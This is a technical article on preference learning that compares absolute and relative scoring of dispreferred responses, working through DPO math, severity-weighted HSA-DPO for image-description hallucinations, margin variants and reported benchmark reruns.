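# Absolute and relative scoring of dispreferred responses in preference learning

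## Preference pairs and the ways a dispreferred response can be scored

Preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between responses to a prompt. For many prompts, such as a request for advice or for a description of a photograph, nobody can write a formula for how good a response is. But people can usually tell which of two responses they prefer, and other AI models can usually make such comparisons too. Preference learning uses a large number of these judgements to make the model more likely to produce text like the preferred responses and less likely to produce text like the dispreferred ones. Developers usually apply it late in training, once a model can already follow instructions.

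The unit of data in preference learning is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. Many papers call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected". The simplest pairs record only which response is preferred. Some methods also attach a number, such as how bad the dispreferred response is or how much worse it is than the preferred one. The first is an absolute score and the second is a relative score, so they carry different information.

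### Making a pair

In the standard recipe, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a model samples two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller picks one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several other methods. A judge can rate several responses one at a time, and the developer then pairs the top-rated one with a random lower-rated one, as was done for the UltraFeedback dataset. In mathematics, a developer can use a checking program to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The developer can also take the preferred response from a large model and the dispreferred response from a small one, relying on the difference in size instead of a judgement of the responses. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 both did this, with a large model about fifty times the size of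 the small one.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), each preference pair starts instead from a single flawed response, an image description that mentions things not in the image. A detector model finds the unsupported claims, a second model rewrites the response without them, and the rewrite is preferred over the original.

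The route determines which scores a developer already has. UltraFeedback's route produces a rating for each response before any pair exists. Detection and rewriting produces a list of errors, but only for the dispreferred response. Pairing a large model's response with a small model's produces no scores.

A preferred response need not be a good one. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just better than the alternative shown, and that every candidate for a prompt may be wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that both responses may be good, both may be poor, or one may be good and the other poor. The preference label is the same in all three cases. Even when labellers record how strongly they prefer one response, developers commonly discard that information. Lambert mentions early work that collected preferences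 on an eight-point scale of strength but used only which response was preferred for training.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. To train it from pairs, developers need a rule that connects two numbers to a choice, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

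P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r(x, y) is the score of response y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If y₁ scores 2 points higher than y₂, its chance is about 88%, and if it scores 8 points higher, its chance is more than 99.9%.

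The preferred response is y⁺ and the dispreferred one is y⁻. Training adjusts the reward model r to maximise the probability of the observed choices, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs.

That expression depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The added constant is called a prompt offset, and it can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only by such offsets as equivalent, because they predict the same choices between responses to the same prompt.

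Reward models score one response at a time, as a person with a ten-point scale would, but nothing in their training ties any particular reward to "good" or "bad". A reward of 4 is meaningful compared with a reward of 2 for the same prompt, but it may mean very little on its own.

### Direct preference optimization

In the older procedure, developers first train a reward model. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the separate reward model.

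The derivation begins from a known result: the language model that best balances reward against drift has the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, β sets the price of drift, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

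r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But it takes the same value for both members of a pair. It is a prompt offset, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

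Here, π_θ is the model being trained, with weights θ. Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of one response, which is β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under π_θ and its probability under the reference model.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the dispreferred one −110. Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, as it is for every pair in the dataset regardless of the quality of its responses. If training moves both log-probabilities to −115, the implicit rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. If both log-probabilities instead move to −125, the implicit rewards become −0.5 and −1.5. The difference is again 1, so the loss is the same, although the model is now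 less likely than the reference model to produce either response.

DPO weights each pair by how well the model already orders it. In the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, every pair is multiplied by σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. This factor is one half for all pairs at the start and shrinks as the model learns to order a pair correctly; in the example it has dropped to about 0.27. Lambert and Xiao and colleagues both describe DPO as treating all pairs equally, which is right in the sense that the weight does not depend on how bad the dispreferred response is.

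### Quality and likelihood

Papers often use the word "reward" for both the quality of a response and its likelihood. Quality is a judge's assessment of the text and stays fixed while the model trains, whereas likelihood is the text's probability under a particular model, so it changes with every update.

A response's likelihood can differ greatly from its quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should have learned about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Text that repeats the misconception is therefore likely but poor. Length also affects likelihood. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long responses tend to have low likelihood whether they are good or not. *Failure Modes of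 Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) explains that SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens for this reason. The result is called a reward in SimPO, but it is still a likelihood.

The phrase "absolute reward" is the most likely to mislead. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) object that DPO constrains only the relative values of its rewards, and they propose a method that works on the absolute value for each response. This value is the implicit reward of a single response, without subtracting the other response's reward. The usage is sensible, but the value is not a quality rating. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward of +0.5 means that the trained model is about 148 times as likely to produce the response as the reference model is. The response could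 still be excellent or dreadful. Telling these apart would take an absolute score in the other sense, a rating on a fixed scale of quality.

The word "margin" also has two meanings. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) distinguishes an explicit reward margin from an implicit one. The explicit margin is a reward model's estimate of how much better one text is than the other. The implicit margin comes from the language model being trained and measures how much training has widened the gap between the two texts' likelihoods.

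### Two questions about any score

Scoring methods vary independently in which response of the pair they score and what they compare it against, but discussions of scoring tend to conflate the two.

A dataset may include a score for only the dispreferred response, only the preferred response, or both. It may also have one number for the pair as a whole. At least four standards are in use for scoring.

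One way to score a dispreferred response is on a fixed scale. Lambert gives a typical version, which runs from 5 for a response that is correct, clear and notably helpful down to 1 for one that is incorrect or unhelpful. A rater can use such a scale without seeing the other response in the pair, and replacing that response should not change the score.

A response can also be scored relative to the other response in the pair. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) instructs an AI judge to rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly it prefers the first response to the second. The judge should give a 3 whenever the first response is somewhat better, even if neither meets the main requirements of the task. A 3 out of 4 therefore looks like a mark for decent work but may describe the better of two failures. Relative scores can also measure something other than quality, such as the distance in meaning between two texts.

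Some methods compare a response with other samples for the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that draws a group of responses and gives each one an "advantage", which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes as the response's reward relative to the group's mean. A response with reward 7 has an advantage of −1 in a group whose mean is 8, and +3 in a group whose mean is 4. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a version that also divides by the group's spread, so the same two responses can affect the model by different amounts depending on the other responses in the group.

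Finally, a dispreferred response can be scored relative to the reference model, using DPO's implicit reward. Further training changes this score, but replacing the other response in the pair does not directly change it.

A single-sided score, meaning one attached to a single response, can be absolute or relative. A severity score for the errors in a dispreferred response is absolute. The note "eight points worse than the preferred response" on the same text is relative, because it would change if someone rewrote the preferred response. GRPO also gives each response its own relative score.

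### Three pairs on a ten-point scale

Suppose a judge rates the responses in three preference pairs from 1 to 10. A pair's gap is the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred response's, and its level is the mean of the two scores.

| Pair | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 3/1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9/1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

The 9/7 pair might contain two correct explanations, one a little clearer than the other. The 3/1 pair might contain two wrong explanations, one of which is also rude. The 9/1 pair might contain a fine answer and a useless one.

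Suppose three preference pairs are scored 9/7, 3/1 and 9/1, with the preferred response's score first. The dispreferred scores alone are 7, 1 and 1, which don't distinguish 3/1 from 9/1, though only the second pair contains a response worth copying. The gaps alone are 2, 2 and 8, which don't distinguish 9/7 from 3/1. The preferred scores alone don't distinguish 9/7 from 9/1. Recording the scores of both responses distinguishes all three pairs.

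The gap between the two scores and their level, meaning their average, together determine both scores. If the gap is 2 and the level is 8, the scores were 9 and 7. The gap and either score are also enough to recover the other score. A dataset can therefore store both scores or either of these pairs without losing information, but it loses some if it keeps only one number.

The gap leaves out whatever the two responses have in common. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) illustrates this with a small mathematical example. It describes each response by a list of features, with (1, 1) for the preferred response and (1, −1) for the dispreferred one. The difference is (0, 2), so the shared first feature cancels out. Changing the weight that the model places on this feature affects both responses equally and leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In the 3/1 pair, the shared feature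 could be the factual error that makes both explanations wrong.

The arithmetic assumes that the step from 1 to 3 is the same size as the step from 7 to 9, which a rating scale does not guarantee. If one rating point equaled one unit of Bradley–Terry score, judges would choose the better response about 88% of the time in both pairs. But real raters may well find two bad answers harder or easier to rank than two good ones.

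### Where a score enters training

Gaikwad observes that a large class of preference-learning methods compute a score for each response under the model, take the difference, and feed it to a loss function. Methods then vary by adding a term to the difference, multiplying it by a weight, or changing the loss function. Quality scores can be used at any of these points, or earlier, when the developer chooses which pairs to train on.

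Scores can be used only to filter pairs, without entering the loss. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), the preferred response must meet basic thresholds of correctness and the dispreferred response must have definite flaws. These are two separate absolute requirements. If a 3 fails the threshold and a 7 has no definite flaw, only the 9/1 pair is kept. A rule requiring a gap of at least 5 would pick the same pair here, but it would also admit a 6/1 pair, whose preferred response might fail the correctness threshold. Filters can also use measures other than quality. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by the difference in implicit reward, which depends on likelihood.

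A developer can weight a pair's whole loss, which makes the pair count for more or less, or weight only one response's term. Xiao and colleagues multiply the dispreferred response's log-likelihood ratio by a severity score and leave the preferred response's term unchanged.

**A score can set a margin**, which is subtracted from the reward difference before the loss is computed, so the model must separate the two responses by more to reach the same loss. Lambert's example comes from the reward model for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model: if the preferred response has a 5 and the dispreferred one a 2, the margin is 3. One of Viano and colleagues' methods does the same in the DPO loss, using a scaled rating gap as the margin. Once the implicit rewards differ by 2, plain DPO multiplies the pair's update by about 0.12. With a margin of 2 the factor is still 0.5, so the pair gets a much larger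 update. SimPO also has a margin, but it is the same for all pairs and doesn't depend on a score.

*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) takes severity ratings from the data that Xiao and colleagues released and uses them as a margin in the loss, where the earlier paper used them as a weight. Both methods score the same response against the same standard and differ in the loss, so comparing them does not compare kinds of score.

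Ratings can also serve as **targets**. A margin shifts the loss to encourage a certain minimum separation between responses, but the loss keeps falling as the separation grows. A target sets a particular value, and overshooting it is penalized too. Another method of Viano and colleagues adds to the DPO loss the squared difference between the rating gap and the gap in implicit reward, and weights that term more heavily the more the developer trusts the ratings. Chen and colleagues build targets from the ratings of individual responses. They convert all the ratings for a prompt into shares that sum to one, and the shares determine how strongly training pushes each response up.

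A method can also start from two ratings but use only the difference between them. The methods of Viano and colleagues need only this difference. Chen and colleagues use a rating for every response, but they convert the ratings to shares within each prompt. This removes both the prompt offset and the absolute level of the ratings, as subtraction does. For example, with two responses per prompt and unscaled ratings, the pairs 9/7 and 3/1 both yield shares of about 0.88 and 0.12.

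## The case for scoring the dispreferred response alone

Some developers who make preference pairs by finding and correcting errors in a response argue that only the dispreferred response needs a score. Some errors are more serious than others. For example, getting a parked car's colour wrong misleads a reader less than describing a pedestrian on an empty road. Plain DPO makes no use of this difference, and Xiao and colleagues worry that training will therefore remove trivial errors and leave critical ones in place.

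The other half of the argument is that there would be no point in scoring the preferred response. If it is a corrected copy of the dispreferred one, it contains no errors, so its severity score would always be zero. Xiao and colleagues do not defend this step explicitly, but in their method they treat the corrected copy as free of hallucinations (content that the image does not support) and give it no score.

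The approach is also cheap. The model that finds the errors rates them in the same pass, so scoring adds almost no cost. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600 with their own pipeline, compared with $1,600 with GPT-4V (OpenAI's 2023 model for images and text) and $4,800 with human annotators.

### From sentence ratings to one weight

Xiao and colleagues call their method Hallucination Severity-Aware DPO, or HSA-DPO. They first had GPT-4 and GPT-4V annotate a small set of responses sentence by sentence, giving each error a type, a reason and a severity score. Sentences without errors get 0, an error in a minor detail gets 1, a noticeable error that leaves the scene as a whole understandable gets 2, and an error that fundamentally changes the viewer's understanding gets 3. They then trained their detector, an open model, on these annotations.

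The severity of a response, S, is the average over all its sentences, including the clean ones. It enters the DPO loss as a multiplier on the dispreferred response's term:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − S · β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here x includes both the image and the written prompt. When S = 1, the loss is the standard DPO loss. When S = 0, the dispreferred term disappears, and the model can lower the loss only by making the preferred response more likely.

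Xiao and colleagues average the ratings so that a long response does not get a high score merely for having more sentences. But averaging also dilutes serious errors. A ten-sentence description with one major error scores 3/10, or 0.30, while a three-sentence description with one minor error scores 1/3, or 0.33. The method therefore gives slightly more weight to the minor error, although it is meant to give more weight to major ones. The problem mostly goes away when responses are similar in length.

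Xu, Zhu and colleagues avoid this dilution in a later paper, *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They use the same loss but average only over the sentences that contain hallucinations, giving longer sentences more weight. A single error therefore keeps its full score however many clean sentences surround it.

Xu and colleagues also measure severity differently, by asking the model they are about to train whether one of its own faulty sentences contains a hallucination. The sentence gets 0.5 if the model recognises the error, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still does not. They multiply this by a second factor, which starts at 1, rises by 0.5 for each additional type of error in the sentence, and is 1.2 times as large if one of the errors concerns an object. Suppose one sentence includes an invented pedestrian, which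 the model recognises immediately, and another gives the wrong colour for a car, which the model does not recognise even after the explanation. The first scores 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the second scores 1.5. Xiao and colleagues' scale would almost certainly reverse that order. Xu and colleagues' score is still absolute, since it makes no reference to the preferred response, but it depends on the model and largely measures how hard it is to get the model to recognise an error.

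### What the weight does to the text both responses share

Xiao and colleagues intend responses with more severe hallucinations to receive stronger penalties. This holds across pairs at the start of training, when the push against the dispreferred response is proportional to S. But the penalty is stronger than plain DPO's only if S is above 1, which requires the average sentence to be worse than a minor error. The ten-sentence description above gets 30% of DPO's initial push against it, while its preferred counterpart gets the full push in its favour.

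This imbalance matters because a rewrite keeps most of the original text. Let C be the log-likelihood ratio (relative to the reference model) of the part that both responses share, A that of the corrected part, and B that of the erroneous part. Leaving aside the effect of each part on the probability of the text after it, the expression that β multiplies inside the loss is

(C + A) − S(C + B) = (1 − S)C + A − S·B

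In plain DPO, the shared text's contributions cancel. With S = 0.3, 70% of the positive contribution remains, so training makes the shared text more likely, somewhat as if the model were learning to imitate the preferred response. With S = 2, the net contribution is negative, so training makes the shared text less likely, although the detector flagged no problem in it.

The earlier numerical example of DPO, with starting log-probabilities of −120 for the preferred response and −110 for the dispreferred one, shows how much this can change the loss. Plain DPO gave the same loss whether both ended at −115 or both at −125. A weight on the dispreferred term breaks the tie:

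| Weight S | Loss if both end at −115 | Loss if both end at −125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With a weight below 1, the loss is lower when the preferred response has become more likely, but with a weight above 1, it is lower when both responses have become less likely. This side effect is worst for the pairs that the method is meant to prioritise, because the most severe responses get the largest weights.

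The factor 1 − S also turns up in the theory. The derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues relies on the constant β log Z(x) cancelling between the two rewards. If the second reward is first multiplied by S, part of the constant remains:

r(x, y⁺) − S · r(x, y⁻) = β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − S · β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] + (1 − S)β log Z(x)

HSA-DPO's loss omits the last term, so it is the Bradley–Terry loss for a weighted difference in reward only if S or Z(x) is 1.

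A defender could reply that rewards are only defined up to an offset for each prompt, so one may subtract β log Z(x) from all of them to remove the extra term. This works, but the choice of offset now affects the loss, because adding 5 to both rewards adds 5(1 − S) to the weighted difference. Subtracting β log Z(x) gives a reward of zero to a response that is as likely as under the reference model, which has no particular connection with being neither good nor bad. This does not show that HSA-DPO trains worse models, since many useful loss functions lack a derivation. But DPO's derivation does not justify HSA-DPO, so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

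### The same formula with a constant weight

Some of the most relevant experiments use no severity scores. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replace S with the same constant for every pair. They wanted to fix likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred response less likely along with the dispreferred one. They attribute this partly to the similarity between the two responses.

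The analysis compares one training step with the constant against one step of plain DPO. The difference in the preferred response's log-likelihood equals (1 − constant) times a quantity that depends on how closely the two responses' gradients align. This quantity tends to be positive when the responses are similar, so a constant below 1 makes the preferred response likelier than DPO would. A second quantity gives the corresponding change in how well the model separates the two responses. On the UltraFeedback test set, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so lowering the constant usually makes the preferred response likelier but separates the two responses less.

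Yang and colleagues then trained two models with a range of constants and graded them on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability on which GPT-4o was the judge:

| Constant weight | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.65 | 6.314 | 6.494 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

For Llama, a constant weight of 0.8 or 0.9 beat plain DPO by about 0.2 points, but no constant weight beat it for Qwen. Both models did clearly worse at 0.5. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05 on Llama, the model soon produced unreadable text.

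These results complicate any comparison between HSA-DPO and DPO. Multiplying the dispreferred term by severity scores makes the weight differ between pairs and also changes the average weight. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the average weight can improve a model by itself. If the average severity in a dataset were 0.8, a gain over DPO might come entirely from the lower average weight, regardless of which responses had the worst errors. Researchers could test for this by giving every pair the average severity or by shuffling the scores among the pairs. Xiao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Alqahtani and colleagues all compare severity weights with plain DPO, but none of them include either control.

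However, the collapse at 1.05 should not be assumed to apply directly to Xu and colleagues' method. Their own illustration gives a response a weight of 1.5, and they report better models, not ones that produce unreadable text. Their weights vary between pairs, and they trained on 5,000 image descriptions, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. It is hard to say which of these differences matters. Yang and colleagues also suggest varying the weight between pairs, but they would set it below 1 where the gradients of the two responses agree and above 1 where they conflict. That weight depends on both responses and is not directly connected to how bad the dispreferred one is.

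### Gains in 2024 and a rerun in 2026

Xiao and colleagues' main comparison used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. On Object HalBench, which tests image descriptions, they report CHAIRs, the percentage of responses that mention at least one object not in the image. This score fell from 46.3 for the original model to 6.7 with plain DPO and 5.3 with HSA-DPO, which adds severity weights. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 15.5% with DPO and 13.4% with HSA-DPO.

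Plain DPO on the corrected pairs thus accounts for nearly all of the improvement. How Xiao and colleagues made the pairs mattered far more than the weights did. When the rewriting model corrected responses without the detector's list of errors, CHAIRs was 42.1.

Weighting by severity reduced hallucination further on both measures. With Qwen-VL-Chat as the starting model, CHAIRs fell from 14.3 with DPO to 11.0 with HSA-DPO, and AMBER's hallucination rate fell from 19.7% to 19.0%. HSA-DPO is also supposed to remove the most serious errors first, but the evidence for that is weaker. For the LLaVA model, GPT-4V's severity rating of the remaining hallucinations fell by about 8%, from 0.65 to 0.60, while CHAIRs fell by 21% and AMBER's hallucination rate by 14%. If the weights made training focus on the worst errors, one would expect severity to fall at least as fast as frequency.

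Xu and colleagues found a gain of similar size on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding their severity weights to DPO, with the same selection of images, reduced CHAIRs from 5.6 to 4.5 and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 0.49 to 0.44, a difference of about five of that test's 96 questions.

In November 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues reran the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the pairs and scores that Xiao and colleagues had released. They trained one model with plain DPO, one with HSA-DPO as published, and two with a severity margin. Before the two margin runs, AI judges checked the pairs and another model repaired some of those that failed. The judges got only a list of criteria for the "zero-shot" run, and two worked examples as well for the "two-shot" run.

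| Model | CHAIRs | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.00 | 35.90 | 51.70 |
| DPO | 37.67 | 25.20 | 49.90 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 25.10 | 50.00 |
| Severity margin, zero-shot judges | 36.00 | 25.50 | 49.60 |
| Severity margin, two-shot judges | 40.33 | 26.90 | 50.40 |

Coverage measures how much of the visible content a description mentions, so higher is better, while the other two scores should be low.

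The differences in score are small, and DPO and HSA-DPO are practically tied. All five CHAIRs scores are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be with 300 test responses. If there were 300, DPO and HSA-DPO differ by one response, the better margin run beats DPO by five, and the standard error of a single score near 37% is about 2.8 points. With 300 responses, the fall from 6.7 to 5.3 in the 2024 result would also be small, from 20 faulty descriptions to 16.

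The rerun does not cleanly refute the earlier result, though. Alqahtani and colleagues used one starting model, trained for one pass over the data and did not repeat any run with a different random seed. Their training also lowered CHAIRs much less, from 53 to about 38, compared with a drop from 46 to below 7 in Xiao and colleagues' work. Xiao and colleagues do not give the size of their LLaVA-1.5, and the two evaluations may follow different protocols. Severity weights may help only once training has removed most of the easy errors. The simpler explanation is that their effect is small enough for a modest change in the set-up to hide it.

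### A margin too small to matter

The lowest CHAIRs in the rerun came from a run with a severity margin, which might look like support for scoring severity in some form. The size of the margin makes this unlikely. Alqahtani and colleagues use the loss

L = −log σ( β[Δ − λS̄] )

where Δ is the preferred response's log-likelihood ratio minus the dispreferred response's, and S̄ is the severity divided by 3, so that it runs from 0 to 1. They set λ to 0.5 and β to 0.1. Even for the worst possible response, the margin therefore shifts the number inside σ by only 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.

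At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the factor that scales a pair's update is 0.50 without a margin and 0.5125 with the largest margin. The factor is about 0.504 when the response's errors are all minor, so a pair with a major error gets an update less than 2% larger than a pair with a minor one. In HSA-DPO, by contrast, tripling the severity triples the initial push against the dispreferred response.

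Alqahtani and colleagues also compute severity differently for the margin. They average only over the errors that have a score, leaving out clean sentences, whereas their run of HSA-DPO uses the score that came with the released data. A response with one major error in ten sentences then has a severity of 3, and a response with one minor error in three sentences has a severity of 1. This corrects the ranking, since averaging over all sentences would make the second response slightly more severe, but the margin is so small that the correction hardly affects training.

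The margin runs differ from the DPO run in both data and loss function, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the loss function. The two margin runs share a loss function, yet their CHAIRs scores are 4.33 points apart, one better than plain DPO and one worse. In this study, the judging, the repairs or chance made more difference than the choice between DPO and a severity score.

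### Weighting the pair or the tokens

The problems with the shared text and with Z(x) arise from multiplying only one response's term. A developer can still score the dispreferred response alone and avoid both problems by multiplying the whole pair's loss by that score. The pushes on the two responses then stay in balance, and Z(x) cancels as usual.

*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2024) scores the dispreferred response alone for a model that reads medical images. In the pairs whose responses differ in text, the dispreferred response contains a deliberate or sampled medical error. A group of medical language models reads only that response, without the image, and passes a score from one model to the next until they agree.

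The score measures clinical relevance, not severity. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a low-relevance response that reports a gallstone in the lung. They reason that a model can easily tell such nonsense from a proper answer, so the pair teaches it little. On a severity scale, this error would presumably count as major and get a high weight. Both methods score the dispreferred response on a fixed scale, but they may give the most weight to different pairs. The fact that errors differ in seriousness does not settle which pairs matter most, because the most serious error need not be the most instructive. Experiments that vary the dispreferred response's reward bear more directly on that question.

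Adding the relevance weights to these text pairs raised Zhu and colleagues' average score from 55.65 to 57.62 on SLAKE and from 47.23 to 48.67 on VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images. For written reports on chest X-rays, the average rose from 10.95 to 15.66 on one dataset but only from 6.55 to 6.58 on another. As with the severity methods, the baseline is unweighted training, not training with shuffled weights. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) also weight whole pairs in *When Prompts Override Vision*, but they use the distance in meaning between the two responses, which is a relative score.

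Another option is to weight parts of a response. HSA-DPO applies the same number to every sentence of the dispreferred response, including the accurate ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) instead turns GPT-4V's hallucination scores into weights that concentrate training on the erroneous passages and their corrections. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the dispreferred response a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens whose penalty would interfere with preferred behaviour. No token gets a larger penalty than under plain DPO, which rules out weights like the 1.05 that broke Yang and colleagues' model. However, the weights in *GAW-PO* estimate this interference, not how serious an error is.

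### Whether the preferred response is sound

Every version of the argument for scoring only the dispreferred response assumes that the preferred response is good. How safe this assumption is depends on where the preferred response comes from. Zhu and colleagues use the reference answer from a medical dataset. Xiao and colleagues have an open model rewrite the response using a list of detected errors, and both the list and the rewrite can contain mistakes.

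Their detector does well by 2024 standards, finding 88.8% of the hallucinated passages in a benchmark that they labelled by hand. An error that it misses adds nothing to the severity score and is likely to survive into the preferred response, because the detector didn't flag it for the rewriting model. The errors missing from the score are therefore the same ones that make the assumption about the preferred response false. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V to both detect and correct errors, and a manual check put its accuracy at 93.5%.

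Alqahtani and colleagues provide the most direct test. They showed two AI judges, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, each of the 8,386 released pairs together with its image. The judges were to approve a pair if the rewrite clearly improved on the original, reduced the known hallucination and introduced no important new one. A pair failed only if both judges rejected it. This happened to 568 pairs (7%) when the judges had only these criteria, and to 1,254 (15%) when they also had the two worked examples.

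Neither figure is the share of preferred responses that contain hallucinations, because the judges could also refuse a pair if the rewrite had lost essential correct content or was not clearly better than the original. The judges can be wrong, as the jump from 7% to 15% after a change of prompt suggests, and Alqahtani and colleagues did not have people check their verdicts. But requiring both judges to refuse makes the test lenient. A noticeable minority of the rewrites are probably doubtful, perhaps one in ten, though that number is quite uncertain.

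A score for the dispreferred response does not reflect faults in the preferred response. Suppose a description mentions a dog that isn't there and gives an umbrella the wrong colour, and the rewrite corrects the umbrella but leaves the dog. The original gets the same severity score as it would if the rewrite were perfect, and training pushes the model towards a description that still mentions the dog. The rerun shows the same problem with real data. LLaVA-1.5 rewrote the preferred responses of pairs that had failed, and a third judge approved 244 of the repaired pairs in the zero-shot run and 746 in the two-shot run. All of these pairs kept their old severity scores, even though their preferred responses had changed.

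In HSA-DPO, the fault matters most in pairs with the lowest severity scores, because the preferred response always has a weight of 1. When the severity is 0.30, the initial push towards the preferred response is more than three times as strong as the push away from the dispreferred one, so training comes close to simply imitating the preferred response, which nobody has scored.

Developers can respond by checking the preferred responses once and discarding or repairing the bad ones, as Alqahtani and colleagues did. This may well be sensible, although their two runs with checked pairs give no clear sign that it helps. But it changes the argument, because the judges have to read each preferred response and approve or reject it, which is itself a way of assessing it.

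## The case for scoring the difference within a pair

A developer who reads both responses in a pair can score how much they differ in quality instead of how bad the dispreferred one is. Much of the case for this relative score comes from the training loss. The losses for DPO and Bradley–Terry reward models depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so neither has an obvious place for a measure of how good or bad the pair is overall.

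### Why a difference might be enough

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt leaves that ranking unchanged, but so does doubling every reward, which doubles every gap. The argument is therefore a good reason to ignore the level of the rewards, but not a reason to measure the gap between them, because the preference label already contains the ranking.

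A better reason to care about the gap between the scores in a pair is that wide gaps make the ranking easier to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from a set of scores with learning from a version that keeps their order but spaces them evenly, which makes the smallest gap as wide as possible. Even spacing gave more accurate rankings, especially for the closest pairs, though the advantage shrank with more data.

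Subtraction also removes some of a rater's errors. Suppose a rater gives a response of quality q the score aq + b, where b is the rater's generosity and a is how much of the scale the rater uses. The gap is then a(q⁺ − q⁻), which does not contain b. A rater who marks everything two points too low turns a 9/7 pair into 7/5 but still reports a gap of 2. This only works if the same rater scores both responses. The gap still depends on a, so a rater who uses half the scale reports a gap of 1. A rater who gives long answers an extra point exaggerates the gap whenever the preferred answer is the longer one. Independent errors in the two scores don't cancel, so the gap can be noisier than either score.

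Raters can also compare the responses directly, which picks up differences that a coarse scale misses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response on a five-point scale and then said which they preferred and how strongly. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, so that subtracting the ratings would give zero, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

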